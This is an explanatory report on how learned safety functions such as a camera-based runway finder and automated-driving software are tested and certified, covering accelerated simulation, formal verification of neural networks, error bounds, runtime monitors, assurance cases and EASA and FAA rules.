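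Arief and colleagues propose a safer version that estimates an upper limit on the failure rate instead of the exact rate. They train a classifier to draw a boundary around the dangerous conditions, wide enough to include every failure, and use importance sampling to estimate how often conditions fall inside it. If the classifier is poor, the limit is too high, which is safer than a limit that is too low. The guarantee assumes, roughly, that making a condition worse never turns a failure into a success. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) shows that even under this assumption, the cross-entropy and splitting methods can underestimate the rate without warning.

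The assumption seems doubtful for a camera function. Fog makes a runway harder to see but also softens glare, so an approach that fails in bright sun might succeed in light mist.

### Accelerated driving tests

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applied importance sampling to whole drives. The simulated traffic followed patterns from recorded driving, except that at selected moments a selected car did something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the automated car. Suppose a driver has a one in 10,000 chance of cutting in at a given moment, and the test raises this to one in ten. A crash that follows then counts with a weight of one thousandth. If the test raises the odds at two moments, the testers multiply the two weights.

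A drive contains thousands of such moments. If the simulator altered the odds at all of them, the products would range from nearly zero to enormous, and a few crashes would dominate the estimate. The other cars therefore have to drive normally nearly all the time, and a neural network has to learn when a dangerous manoeuvre is worth making. Training it is difficult because almost all driving is uneventful. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this problem more generally. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data, which in one comparison discarded 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

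The researchers compared the method with ordinary simulation on a two-lane motorway. In about 234 million ordinary tests of 400 metres each, the automated car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million tests. It crashed about 20,000 times as often in the altered traffic, but after weighting, that crash rate matched the ordinary one within the precision of the experiment. To get within 30% of the true rate, ordinary simulation needed about 190 million tests and the accelerated version about 91,000, roughly 2,100 times fewer.

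This comparison is the best evidence in the study because it would have exposed a kind of crash that the altered traffic never produced, if that kind of crash was common enough. The comparison did show that the estimated crash rate was too low when the researchers trained the network on data from its own current strategy, so they had to collect the data differently. This check is not possible for a system so safe that nobody can run enough ordinary tests.

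Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two empty test tracks. The car's computer received simulated traffic, so the car could "crash" without hitting anything. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 at Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban track. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests at each, over 100,000 times as many. Nobody could run that many for comparison, so the accuracy of these two estimates depends on the simulated traffic and the earlier checks.

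The speed-up does not narrow the reality gap. The method reproduces the car's crash rate in simulated traffic, which matches the real crash rate only if that traffic behaves like real drivers. The study varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but not, for example, the weather. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) similarly criticizes rare-event methods in general for often using simplified probability models, which make them somewhat less realistic.

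The Michigan group has since turned the method into a proposed independent test for automated vehicles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) sets out the procedure, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply it to a newer version of Autoware in *Part II*. The test checks 14 specific skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, and separately uses accelerated traffic to estimate a crash rate.

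The software passed the tests for 6 of the 14 skills. It collided in 79% of the simulated tests with pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The testers deliberately overrepresented difficult cases, so this figure is not a collision rate for real streets. Testing in accelerated traffic produced an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. It also revealed that the car stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a problem the developers fixed.

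Liu and colleagues checked their traffic model against real accident records. Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan, and the mix of crash types was similar. This is a better check than the one the 2023 article describes. But it still compares overall rates for human drivers, who may react differently to an automated car, particularly one that stops unexpectedly at roundabouts.

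The new result extends the method to a more complicated setting, but it is a weak test of how well the method handles rare events. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, ordinary simulation would need only about 10,000 miles to reach the precision used in the 2023 study. The researchers are also largely from the same group, so the result is not independent confirmation.

The two studies give very different pictures of Autoware's safety. The number of ordinary tests that Feng and colleagues calculated for Mcity implies about 1.4 crashes per million tests, which would match the 2026 rate only if each test were less than a metre long. The software versions and traffic models differed, and the earlier estimate came from a real car on the track, so the results do not necessarily contradict each other. But a buyer who saw only one figure could not tell from its small margin of error that the other study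 would give her a very different idea of how safe the software is.

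## What a passed case says about nearby cases

Every test approach, real or simulated, puts one particular series of pictures through the network. The camera will never take exactly the same pictures in service, because the sun will be a degree higher or the lens slightly dirtier. A failure rate from a random sample accounts for this variation, because it is an average over all the approaches the sample came from. But it is little help in predicting how the network will handle a particular approach that differs only slightly from one that passed.

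### Changing a case that passed

The easiest way to learn more about nearby cases is a perturbation test. Testers take a picture that the function got right, change it in a way that should not affect the answer, and run the function again. They might darken a runway picture by 10%, blur it slightly or add a few dead pixels. The runway is still in the same place, so the old label still applies, and one labelled picture can produce hundreds of tests.

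The label stops applying if the change is too strong. In a nearly black picture, the right answer may be that no runway is visible. The function's owner therefore has to decide how much change is realistic, as with Renault's weld inspector. The runway finder's operational design domain (ODD) already settles part of this by allowing dirt or water on at most 2% of the lens. For blur, the owner could photograph a test chart with cameras that have flown for a year and measure how much sharpness they have lost. An authority can check a limit set this way, but it should reject one that the developers chose because the network still passed at that level.

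Metamorphic tests change an input in a way that should alter the output predictably. If testers shift a picture 20 pixels to the left, the reported runway position should move 20 pixels to the left. If they mirror the picture, the reported position should be mirrored too. Testers only compare the two outputs with each other, so they don't need to know where the runway really is and can use thousands of unlabelled pictures from ordinary flights.

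A function can pass the mirroring test while being consistently wrong, for example if it mistakes the taxiway for the runway in both the original picture and the mirrored one. A failure on the mirrored picture may not matter, because the picture also shows the runway number backwards, which never happens in service.

Both kinds of test cover only the versions someone tried. A function that works on pictures 10% and 20% darker could still fail at 15%. Like a search for failures in a simulator, these tests can reveal weaknesses but don't give a failure rate. If the runway finder starts to fail at a level of blur that one camera in ten reaches within a year, the airline can replace its cameras sooner.

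### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification can cover the inputs between tested cases. Engineers state a property and a region of inputs, and a program called a solver tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region or to find an input that violates it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system.

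ACAS Xu relied on a table of more than 2 gigabytes that listed the right advice for each situation. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system then selects the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also accepts all the values between the tested ones.

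One property deals with another aircraft coming almost straight at the drone. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" under these conditions:

- The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4° of straight ahead.
- Its heading is at most about 2.4° from exactly opposite.
- The drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more.

The solver searches for a violation, meaning an input within these limits for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved. This is hard because the network has 300 nodes, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given combination of positive and zero nodes, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve, but 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or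 about 10⁹⁰.

A tiny network shows how a solver can avoid trying them all. It has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two nodes:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each node can reach 1, so a rough estimate gives a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove the property. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is zero or more, the second node is zero and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is zero or less, the first node is zero and *y* is at most 1. These two cases prove the property for infinitely many values of *x*.

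Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, splits as rarely as it can. It temporarily lets nodes take inconsistent values, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a node only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours in total.

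For one other property, Reluplex ran out of time on four of the 45 networks, and for another, it ran out of time on the only network it tried. It also found violations. A network that had just advised a weak left turn should have either repeated that advice or declared the aircraft clear, but Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, which confirmed a fault already seen in simulation.

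Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. This turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The solver's result was correct, but the system didn't need to satisfy the property. Engineers therefore have to validate their properties as they would any other requirement.

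Proving even a sensible property may guarantee less than it seems to. At the speeds in the head-on property, the two aircraft would cover the distance between them in less than a second, and a strong turn is 3° per second, so the drone could hardly change course in that time. The proof shows that the network doesn't classify this situation as clear, but not that following its advice would prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of how the aircraft move.

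Researchers measured how far a single result extends to nearby inputs. Around three of five arbitrarily chosen inputs, changing each of the network's input values by up to 0.1 never altered its advice. Around another, a change of 0.05 was enough to alter it. The range of nearby inputs that a passed case covers can therefore vary widely, and testers can't determine that range from the pass alone.

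### What the tools can handle now

Researchers compare solvers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The best tools use the same idea as the tiny example. They calculate limits on what each node can output, and split the problem when those limits are too loose.

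The ACAS Xu problems are now routine. Three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds each, including those Reluplex had left unfinished. The 2026 results for some larger networks are below. "Settled" means the best tool either proved the property or found a violation.

| Network's task | Parameters | Region of inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 of 186 |
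| Predicting how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | Ranges of sensor readings | 62 of 62 |
| Recognising indoor objects from a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Movements of about 0.01 mm or turns of about 0.00025° | 99 of 100 |
| Sorting photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |

The last row shows that solvers can process very large networks. But the description of those problems leaves out how far each pixel value could change, so the result doesn't show how much disturbance the networks can tolerate.

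The size of the region is a more serious limit than the size of the network. A solver can cover wide ranges of speed and distance when the network has only a few inputs, but when the inputs are pictures, it can usually cover only very small changes to each one. For example, a proof that covered 0.01 millimetres of an aircraft's movement would cover about a seventh of a microsecond of an approach at 70 metres per second, which is too short to include the next picture from the same approach.

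The network for aircraft parts comes from Collins Aerospace, which also worked with EASA on a project that EASA describes as investigating how formal methods could contribute to the assurance of learned functions. One of the properties in the competition requires the predicted lifetime to move in the right direction as the sensor readings change. A metamorphic test would check this for a few shifts in the readings, while a proof covers every shift in the range. Across all the properties for this network, 45 held and 17 did not.

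Training a network to resist small changes can make its behavior easier to prove, but it lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues tested networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One was right on 83.5% of unaltered pictures, and a solver could prove that it stayed right on 66.0% when every pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. Another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, was right on 57.2% of unaltered pictures and provably stayed right on 35.5% under changes of that size. A quality manager would be unlikely to accept a weld inspection system that was wrong on about two pictures in five, even if its correct answers were easier to prove.

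An applicant also has to show that the solver is right. A claim that no violation exists is much harder to check than a reported violation, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the input that the solver found. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the organisers penalised one tool 94 times for incorrect or unsupported answers, another 58 times, and the winner once. On a set of 200 problems about a newer type of image network, one tool reported proving them all, while the next best proved 123. That result may be correct, but the set left out most of the problems with known violations, so it could not reliably expose false proofs.

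The overall runner-up had no penalties, and its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. An authority would presumably still want more than a good competition record before relying on it. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, and then it would matter less who or what wrote the solver.

### Why a proof about pixels does not cover fog

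A digital picture typically stores brightness in steps from 0 to 255. A proof for changes of up to 2/255 covers every picture in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most two steps. In an invented example, fog might darken a white runway stripe from 220 to 170 and lighten the asphalt around it from 90 to 150. These changes of 50 and 60 steps are far above the limit, so the proof does not cover the foggy picture.

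Allowing changes of 60 steps would include the foggy picture, but also pictures that no camera will ever take. In some of them the runway's stripes have almost disappeared, and in others the plain taxiway has stripes. No function could be right about all of these, so the solver would soon find a violation, and the developers would learn nothing about fog from it.

The proof lets each pixel change independently, but real fog changes pixels together, and changes them more for distant objects. Engineers can instead put a program that adds fog to pictures in front of the network, and have the solver check a range of fog densities rather than a range of pixel values.

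The competition includes problems of this kind. In one set, a trained network generates images of a taxiway from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and a second network uses those images to steer. Together the two networks have only four inputs. The task in each of the 60 problems was to determine whether the steering stayed close to a simpler formula, and several tools settled all 60.

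Such a proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator learned only from clear days, it can't produce snow, and nobody can program it to produce weather that nobody has thought of. Even if it can produce fog, the engineers still have to show that this fog affects the network as real fog does, which is the same reality gap that limits simulators.

### Bounds on the error in service

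Proofs about regions do not show how often real inputs fall inside them. Generalisation bounds instead limit how far the error rate on new cases can exceed the rate on cases already seen, provided that both sets of cases come from the same distribution.

One simple version assumes that training selects one network from *M* possible ones, using *n* independent examples. With confidence 1 − δ:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

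The term ln *M* is there because the more networks there are to choose from, the more likely one of them is to fit the training examples by chance.

For neural networks, this version gives bounds too loose to be useful. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, there are 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and ln *M* is about 288,000. With a million training examples and 95% confidence, the error rate on new cases could be up to 38 percentage points higher than on the training cases. Reducing that gap to one in 10,000 would take about 14 trillion examples. For the photograph sorter, with 138 million parameters, a million examples give a bound above 100%, which every network satisfies. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds, but these require further assumptions or more information about the network and its training.

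With a fresh test set, the network is already fixed when the testers draw the cases, so *M* is 1 and ln *M* is zero. With 29,956 test approaches, the possible difference falls to 0.7 percentage points. Because none of these approaches failed, the calculation for runs without a failure supports a much tighter limit of one in 10,000. An ordinary random test of a finished function therefore already provides a generalisation bound, usually a much more useful one than the training data can.

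EASA and Daedalean examined these guarantees in Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), a 2020 joint study on what EASA describes as the challenges of using neural networks in aviation. According to Aviation Today (2021), they took the general view that the future use of neural networks in safety-critical avionics is technically feasible.

In the follow-up report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write that the first study had discussed how generalisation guarantees would be used in a safety assessment, complemented by runtime monitoring and filtering. Filtering combines outputs over time so that one bad picture has less effect. The guarantees were therefore one part of the safety case, and the aircraft would also need other protection.

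Cima and colleagues also stress that a guarantee must still hold when the network is moved from the developers' computers to the aircraft. Developers may shrink a network to fit the onboard hardware, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits. This can change some of its answers, so a bound for the original does not automatically apply to the smaller version. They also call it an essential prerequisite that the inputs in operation fit the distribution identified during development. No bound can ensure this, so something on the aircraft has to check it.

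### Monitors and their own mistakes

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the function's inputs or outputs can be relied on. If they can't, it can warn the crew or switch the function off. Braunschweig and colleagues list self-monitoring among the challenges for Confiance.ai. They want as formal a definition of the ODD as possible, an alert when the system nears the boundary, and a mechanism that stops the system once it has crossed.

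The height of the sun is the easy part, because a program can calculate it from the time and the aircraft's position, and engineers can verify that program like any other airborne software. Visibility is harder, because an airport's measurement may not describe the air between the aircraft and the runway. Inputs that differ from the training data in ways the ODD doesn't mention are the hardest. For these, a monitor can compare each picture, or the values inside the network, with those from training, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

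Such a monitor can make two kinds of mistake. It misses an unfamiliar input, or it raises a false alarm on a familiar one. A lower threshold reduces the misses and increases the false alarms. Suppose that 2% of the runway finder's approaches end up outside its ODD, perhaps because fog thickens on the way down, and that it reports a wrong position on 5% of those. Without a monitor, this alone would cause one wrong position in 1,000 approaches, ten times the limit. With invented rates, three settings of the monitor would give these results:

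| Unfamiliar approaches missed | False alarms on familiar approaches | Wrong positions that get through | False alarms per 10,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 1 in 3,300 | 10 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 98 |
| 1% | 8% | 1 in 100,000 | 784 |

The middle setting uses up the whole allowance of one wrong position in 10,000 approaches, leaving none for errors inside the ODD. The strictest setting leaves plenty, but it withdraws the function on nearly one familiar approach in 12. An airline may decide such a runway finder isn't worth buying, and crews who get that many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

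The third column also holds only if the monitor misses the same share of unfamiliar approaches whether the function is right or wrong. This may be too optimistic, because a picture that looks normal to the monitor may also mislead the function. In the worst case, the function gives a wrong position on every approach the monitor misses. Even the strictest setting would then let through one in 5,000, twice the limit. A separate check on the output may catch some of these wrong positions, but the pass mark already relies on that check.

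The monitor therefore needs its own validation. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of unfamiliar approaches, testers must run it on 299 independent ones without a miss. That is far fewer than the function itself needs, but where to draw them from is not obvious. Testers can collect approaches in fog, at night and over snow to measure how well the monitor recognises those as unfamiliar, but it might still miss smoke from a forest fire. Any miss rate, including a published one, applies only to the mix of unfamiliar inputs used to measure it.

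The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, because ordinary approaches are plentiful. But the testers have to count alarms per approach as well as per picture. If the monitor raises a false alarm on one picture in 1,000, and the alarms are independent, about 63% of approaches with 1,000 pictures will have at least one. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove most of these false alarms, but it would also delay the monitor's response to real fog.

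Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch every failure. The taxiing network that Julian and colleagues tested was vulnerable at the gaps between painted dashes, and a monitor for unusual scenes would not flag those gaps because they are a normal part of the marking.

The testers should also run the function and its monitor together, and record how often the monitor switches the function off. If they measure the failure rate only on approaches where the function stays on, a monitor that rejects every difficult picture will make a mediocre function look excellent.

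## How authorities turn test results into approval

If the runway finder passes 29,956 random approaches without a failure, its maker can tell an authority, with 95% confidence, that the function gives a wrong position in at most one in 10,000 approaches. An inspector may accept the arithmetic and still refuse approval because she doesn't yet know why one in 10,000 is strict enough, whether the tests resembled the approaches the airline flies, or whether the network on the aircraft is the one that passed.

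Makers of critical systems often deal with such doubts in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many industries call it a safety case. As Adler and Klaes (2022) describe in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, engineers make a claim about the whole system and break it into smaller claims, until each is small enough to support with evidence such as a test report. They also write down the assumptions behind every step.

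For the runway finder, the main claim might be that wrong camera outputs lead to hazardous guidance on at most one approach in 10 million. Two smaller claims support it: the function is wrong at most once in 10,000 approaches, and the independent check misses at most one in 1,000 of those wrong outputs. The 29,956 approaches are evidence only for the claim about the function, so the check needs its own tests on approaches where the function went wrong. An unconvinced inspector can point to the step she doubts, which is hard to do with a large set of test reports.

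### Building the argument with AMLAS

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* describes a method for building a safety argument for a machine-learning component. It has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and putting it into the system. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a template for that part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

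Engineers start with the hazards of the whole system, because whether a network's error is dangerous depends on how the network is used. They then decide how much of the risk the learned component has to control. That share may be smaller if the system has a backup that doesn't use machine learning or a person who can step in, although people tend to trust automatic outputs too readily. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given and records this as an explicit assumption. The runway finder could therefore have a flawless safety case and still be unsafe if the aircraft's designers overlooked a hazard.

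The developers then have to express the requirements in terms they can test on a network. In the York guidance's example, a car must identify pedestrians in their correct position from 50 metres away. For the network, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

Translating a limit in metres into one in pixels needs care because the result depends on distance. Suppose the runway finder may place the centreline at most 15 metres off, and each pixel of its camera covers 0.02°. Those 15 metres span about 143 pixels from 300 metres away, but only about 9 from 5 kilometres. A fixed limit of 20 pixels would allow an error of about 35 metres at 5 kilometres and be needlessly strict at 300 metres.

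AMLAS requires three separate data sets. Developers train models on the first and compare candidate models on the second. The third is for verification, and the developers never see it. They also log how they collected, cleaned and extended the data, and check each set for relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. One example in the guidance is a road-sign reader that has to handle 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and the developers have to find the ones with no data and explain why those gaps don't matter.

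Under the York guidance, verification data should test the model "to breaking point", with a particular focus on difficult conditions. One of its examples is a car with its headlights on full beam in fog, on an icy road, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Hand-picked cases like this can reveal weaknesses but can't be used to estimate a failure rate, so the applicant also needs a random sample. The two sets of results should support different claims in the safety case.

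During training, the developers log their decisions and the reasons for them. If verification exposes a weakness, they may have to go back to the data or even to the requirements. The last stage tests the model again inside the system, with the real camera and the computer that will run it. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the applicant still needs the usual standards for the rest of the aircraft or car.

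### What the test results can support

The same 29,956 approaches are strong evidence for some claims in the runway finder's case and no evidence at all for others:

| Claim | What the passed approaches contribute | What else the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| The function is wrong on at most one approach in 10,000 | Direct evidence, with 95% confidence | Records showing that the sample was random and the labels were right |
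| It is equally reliable in low visibility | About 1,500 approaches, enough for a limit of about one in 500 | A larger sample from low visibility |
| The limit is strict enough | Nothing | The hazard analysis and tests of the independent check |
| The ODD covers the conditions crews will meet | Very little | Weather and traffic records, and advice from pilots |
| The function withdraws outside its ODD | Nothing, if every test was inside it | Separate tests of the runtime monitor |
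| The aircraft carries the version that passed | Nothing | Version records and tests on the aircraft's computer |

A reader who sees "one in 10,000" at the top of a test report will probably assume that the figure applies in fog, although only a twentieth of the approaches were in low visibility. If the report states the low-visibility claim separately, readers can see how little evidence supports it before an airline relies on it.

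Some of the missing evidence concerns the development process. For example, testers can recheck a sample of the labels, but an inspector will also want to know who made them and what the labelers did when they disagreed. A process audit, like the one LNE carries out, can support this part of the case for approval, but it does not measure the failure rate.

### Why some companies and auditors are wary

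Adler and Klaes were part of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. They discussed assurance cases at a workshop with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. The workshop focused on factory machinery such as mobile robots, for which the usual safety standards work quite differently.

Those standards assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) according to the risk, and tables list which engineering measures the software needs at that level. Adler and Klaes argue that adding tables for machine learning would be hard to justify, because the existing standards never quantify how effective their software measures are. The standards' target failure probabilities apply only to random hardware faults.

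The targets would also be very hard to meet. At the highest level, SIL 4, a safety function may fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. According to Adler and Klaes, learned models for common classification tasks are typically wrong between one time in ten and one time in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual precautions. The best of these models would fail ten times as often as the most lenient SIL 4 target allows.

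They propose that developers argue each case individually. A developer would first show that ordinary software could hardly do the job, and that other parts of the system limit the harm when the model fails. The developer would then support two claims about the model: its failures are as rare as is reasonably practicable, and they are rare enough to meet the target. Either claim can be true without the other. A model that inspects welds and misses one faulty weld in 100 might meet its target even though a cheap change to the lighting would halve the misses. Another model might be the best anyone can build but miss its target because it overlooks one faulty weld in 20.

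Workshop participants worried most that two auditors could read the same case and reach different decisions. Procedures for assessing an assurance case don't include criteria for accepting it. Auditors could try to reach consistent decisions by putting a number on their confidence in each step. If five necessary claims were each 95% certain and the doubts were independent, the whole argument would be about 77% certain. But someone has to invent most of those percentages, and nobody knows whether the doubts are independent. Adler and Klaes cite a review that found "no plausible justification" for relying on such techniques when deciding which critical systems to deploy.

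A pass mark and a random test reduce this problem, since two auditors who agree on them should interpret the result the same way. The auditors can still disagree about whether the operational profile is realistic or the hazard analysis is complete. I think this possible disagreement is the most serious objection for a manufacturer, who has to spend years on a product before learning what the auditor will accept.

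Companies also worry about revealing their secrets. Adler and Klaes suggest that each supplier write a case for its own component and pass on only what the component guarantees and what it assumes. For example, a supplier might guarantee that its infrared camera will detect workers as long as their clothes don't hide their body heat. The factory can then make rules about clothing. But if the supplier keeps the rest of the argument secret, the factory's engineers can't check it for mistakes, even though they may know things about the site that the supplier doesn't.

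A more ordinary objection is that a checklist takes less thought and can be faster and cheaper to apply. Adler and Klaes say that people with a strong background in both safety engineering and data science are extremely rare. They recommend trial projects where companies and authorities can practise, support for the slow work of writing standards, and closer contact between the AI and safety communities.

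### EASA's draft rules

EASA's guidance on machine learning relies on objectives that an applicant has to meet. When Adler and Klaes wrote, it did not explicitly mention assurance cases. Since April 2022, EASA has had a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). A special condition is a requirement that fills a gap in the existing rules for a particular kind of product. This one refers applicants to EASA's concept papers, which set out the objectives in detail and which EASA describes as already in use on certification projects.

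EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that EASA published its first proposal on 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA plans a second proposal to fit the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Slides published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, show this phase of EASA's work lasting until 2027.

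EASA's first proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work together with them (Level 2). It is limited to supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026, EASA released a new version of its concept paper. AVweb reports that it adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI, and the more autonomous systems of Level 3. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* shows that this paper also went out for comment. Neither document is binding yet.

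The earlier concept papers indicate what an applicant will have to provide. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA adds a process for the data and the training to the usual one for the system, and calls the result "learning assurance". The applicant defines the conditions of use, sets requirements for the data, and checks that the data meet them. The applicant also chooses performance measures, tests the model on independent data that reflect operational conditions, and must be able to trace each version of the model from the raw data to the finished network.

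One objective calls for quantifiable bounds on how well the model will perform on new inputs. A random test of the finished function may be the simplest way to meet it, provided that EASA accepts the sample as representative, but no single method in the MLEAP project could establish representativeness. The guidance also gives little detail on the steps before the test. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* identifies a gap in how to trace the conditions for the whole system to the learned part and then to a single network.

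However good the test results, EASA will initially consider only applications whose learned parts are below assurance levels A and B, the two most critical, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. For a runway finder, the level depends largely on whether a pilot is flying. In Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis, wrong guidance without a warning is "major" if a pilot is flying in clear daylight, which normally corresponds to level C. If the aircraft lands itself, the same error is "catastrophic", which corresponds to level A. EASA could therefore consider the daylight version now but not the automatic one, even if both used the same network.

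EASA also refuses to lower the assurance level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. This seems stricter than AMLAS, which lets a conventional backup reduce what is required of the component. The independent check could still make the runway finder's numerical limit easier to test, but the applicant shouldn't expect to need less development evidence.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns against rules that might appear to give AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations. It wants humans to remain the only decision-makers, and AI systems to meet the same standards as everything else in civil aviation. The second demand is hard to apply because those standards would include coverage tests that a neural network can pass with a single image.

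### The industry standard and the FAA

Regulators usually leave the detailed methods to industry standards. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has been writing the standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. More than 500 engineers had joined the committee by 2021. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *AI/ML and Autonomy in Avionics* gives mid-2026 as the target for the standard's release.

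The committee's plan adds a stage between designing the system and writing its software. In that stage, developers turn the system's requirements into requirements for the data and the model, then collect the data, train the model and verify it. They give programmers a precise description of the trained model and a test set. The programmers can then treat the description as an ordinary specification under DO-178C and use the test set to check that the software on the aircraft behaves like the trained model.

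This division is sensible because it keeps the old methods for the parts they suit. It also means a mistake in the data would pass through all the later checks. If the developers left snowy runways out of the requirements, the programmers could reproduce the model perfectly and the function would still fail in snow.

The FAA started later than EASA and works from individual applications. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's 2024 roadmap sets out its plan to use existing certification methods unless they are clearly insufficient, and to favour low-risk functions at first. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and only learned systems are eligible for the first approvals.

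Where the existing methods don't fit, the applicant and the FAA negotiate an issue paper, a document that settles how one project can show compliance. Collins Aerospace, for example, submitted a description of its cruising-altitude network and the network's ODD, an account of the training data and process, and test results on accuracy and reliability. The FAA approved an issue paper that allows this way of showing compliance under several of its equipment standards.

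That agreement covered evidence for a purely advisory function at level D and did not approve a finished product. A maker of runway finders could reuse the list of documents but would have to negotiate again over how much testing is enough. In Europe, more of the objectives are written down in advance, but the maker would have to wait for the final rules. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* predicts that manufacturers will first seek certification for narrowly defined applications and move on to more complex ones later.

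### A traffic detector still waiting for approval

An AI-based system that spots other aircraft may be among the first to go through the European approval process. CAPA reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, thought such a system might be certified early in 2026. CAPA doesn't name the product, but it is probably PilotEye, from Daedalean, the Swiss company that studied camera-based landing with the FAA.

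PilotEye uses a camera to look for gliders, birds and parachutes that other warning systems may miss. According to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, the FAA and EASA have been assessing the system at the same time. When the article appeared, PilotEye had passed two of four audits, and the third was due to start in the summer of 2025.

No approval seems to have been announced since. AVweb's report from EASA's AI conference in September 2026 describes the new rules and a competition between AI systems, but mentions no certified traffic detector. Expected dates for the first approvals have slipped before. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA's framework would make a first certification possible in 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.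 *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) suggested that a system warning of runway overruns might be approved before a traffic detector.

A delay doesn't mean the tests went badly. The four audits usually cover the plans, development, verification and a final review, in that order. If PilotEye's audits followed this pattern, the authorities had accepted the plans and development by 2025 but had not finished reviewing the test results.

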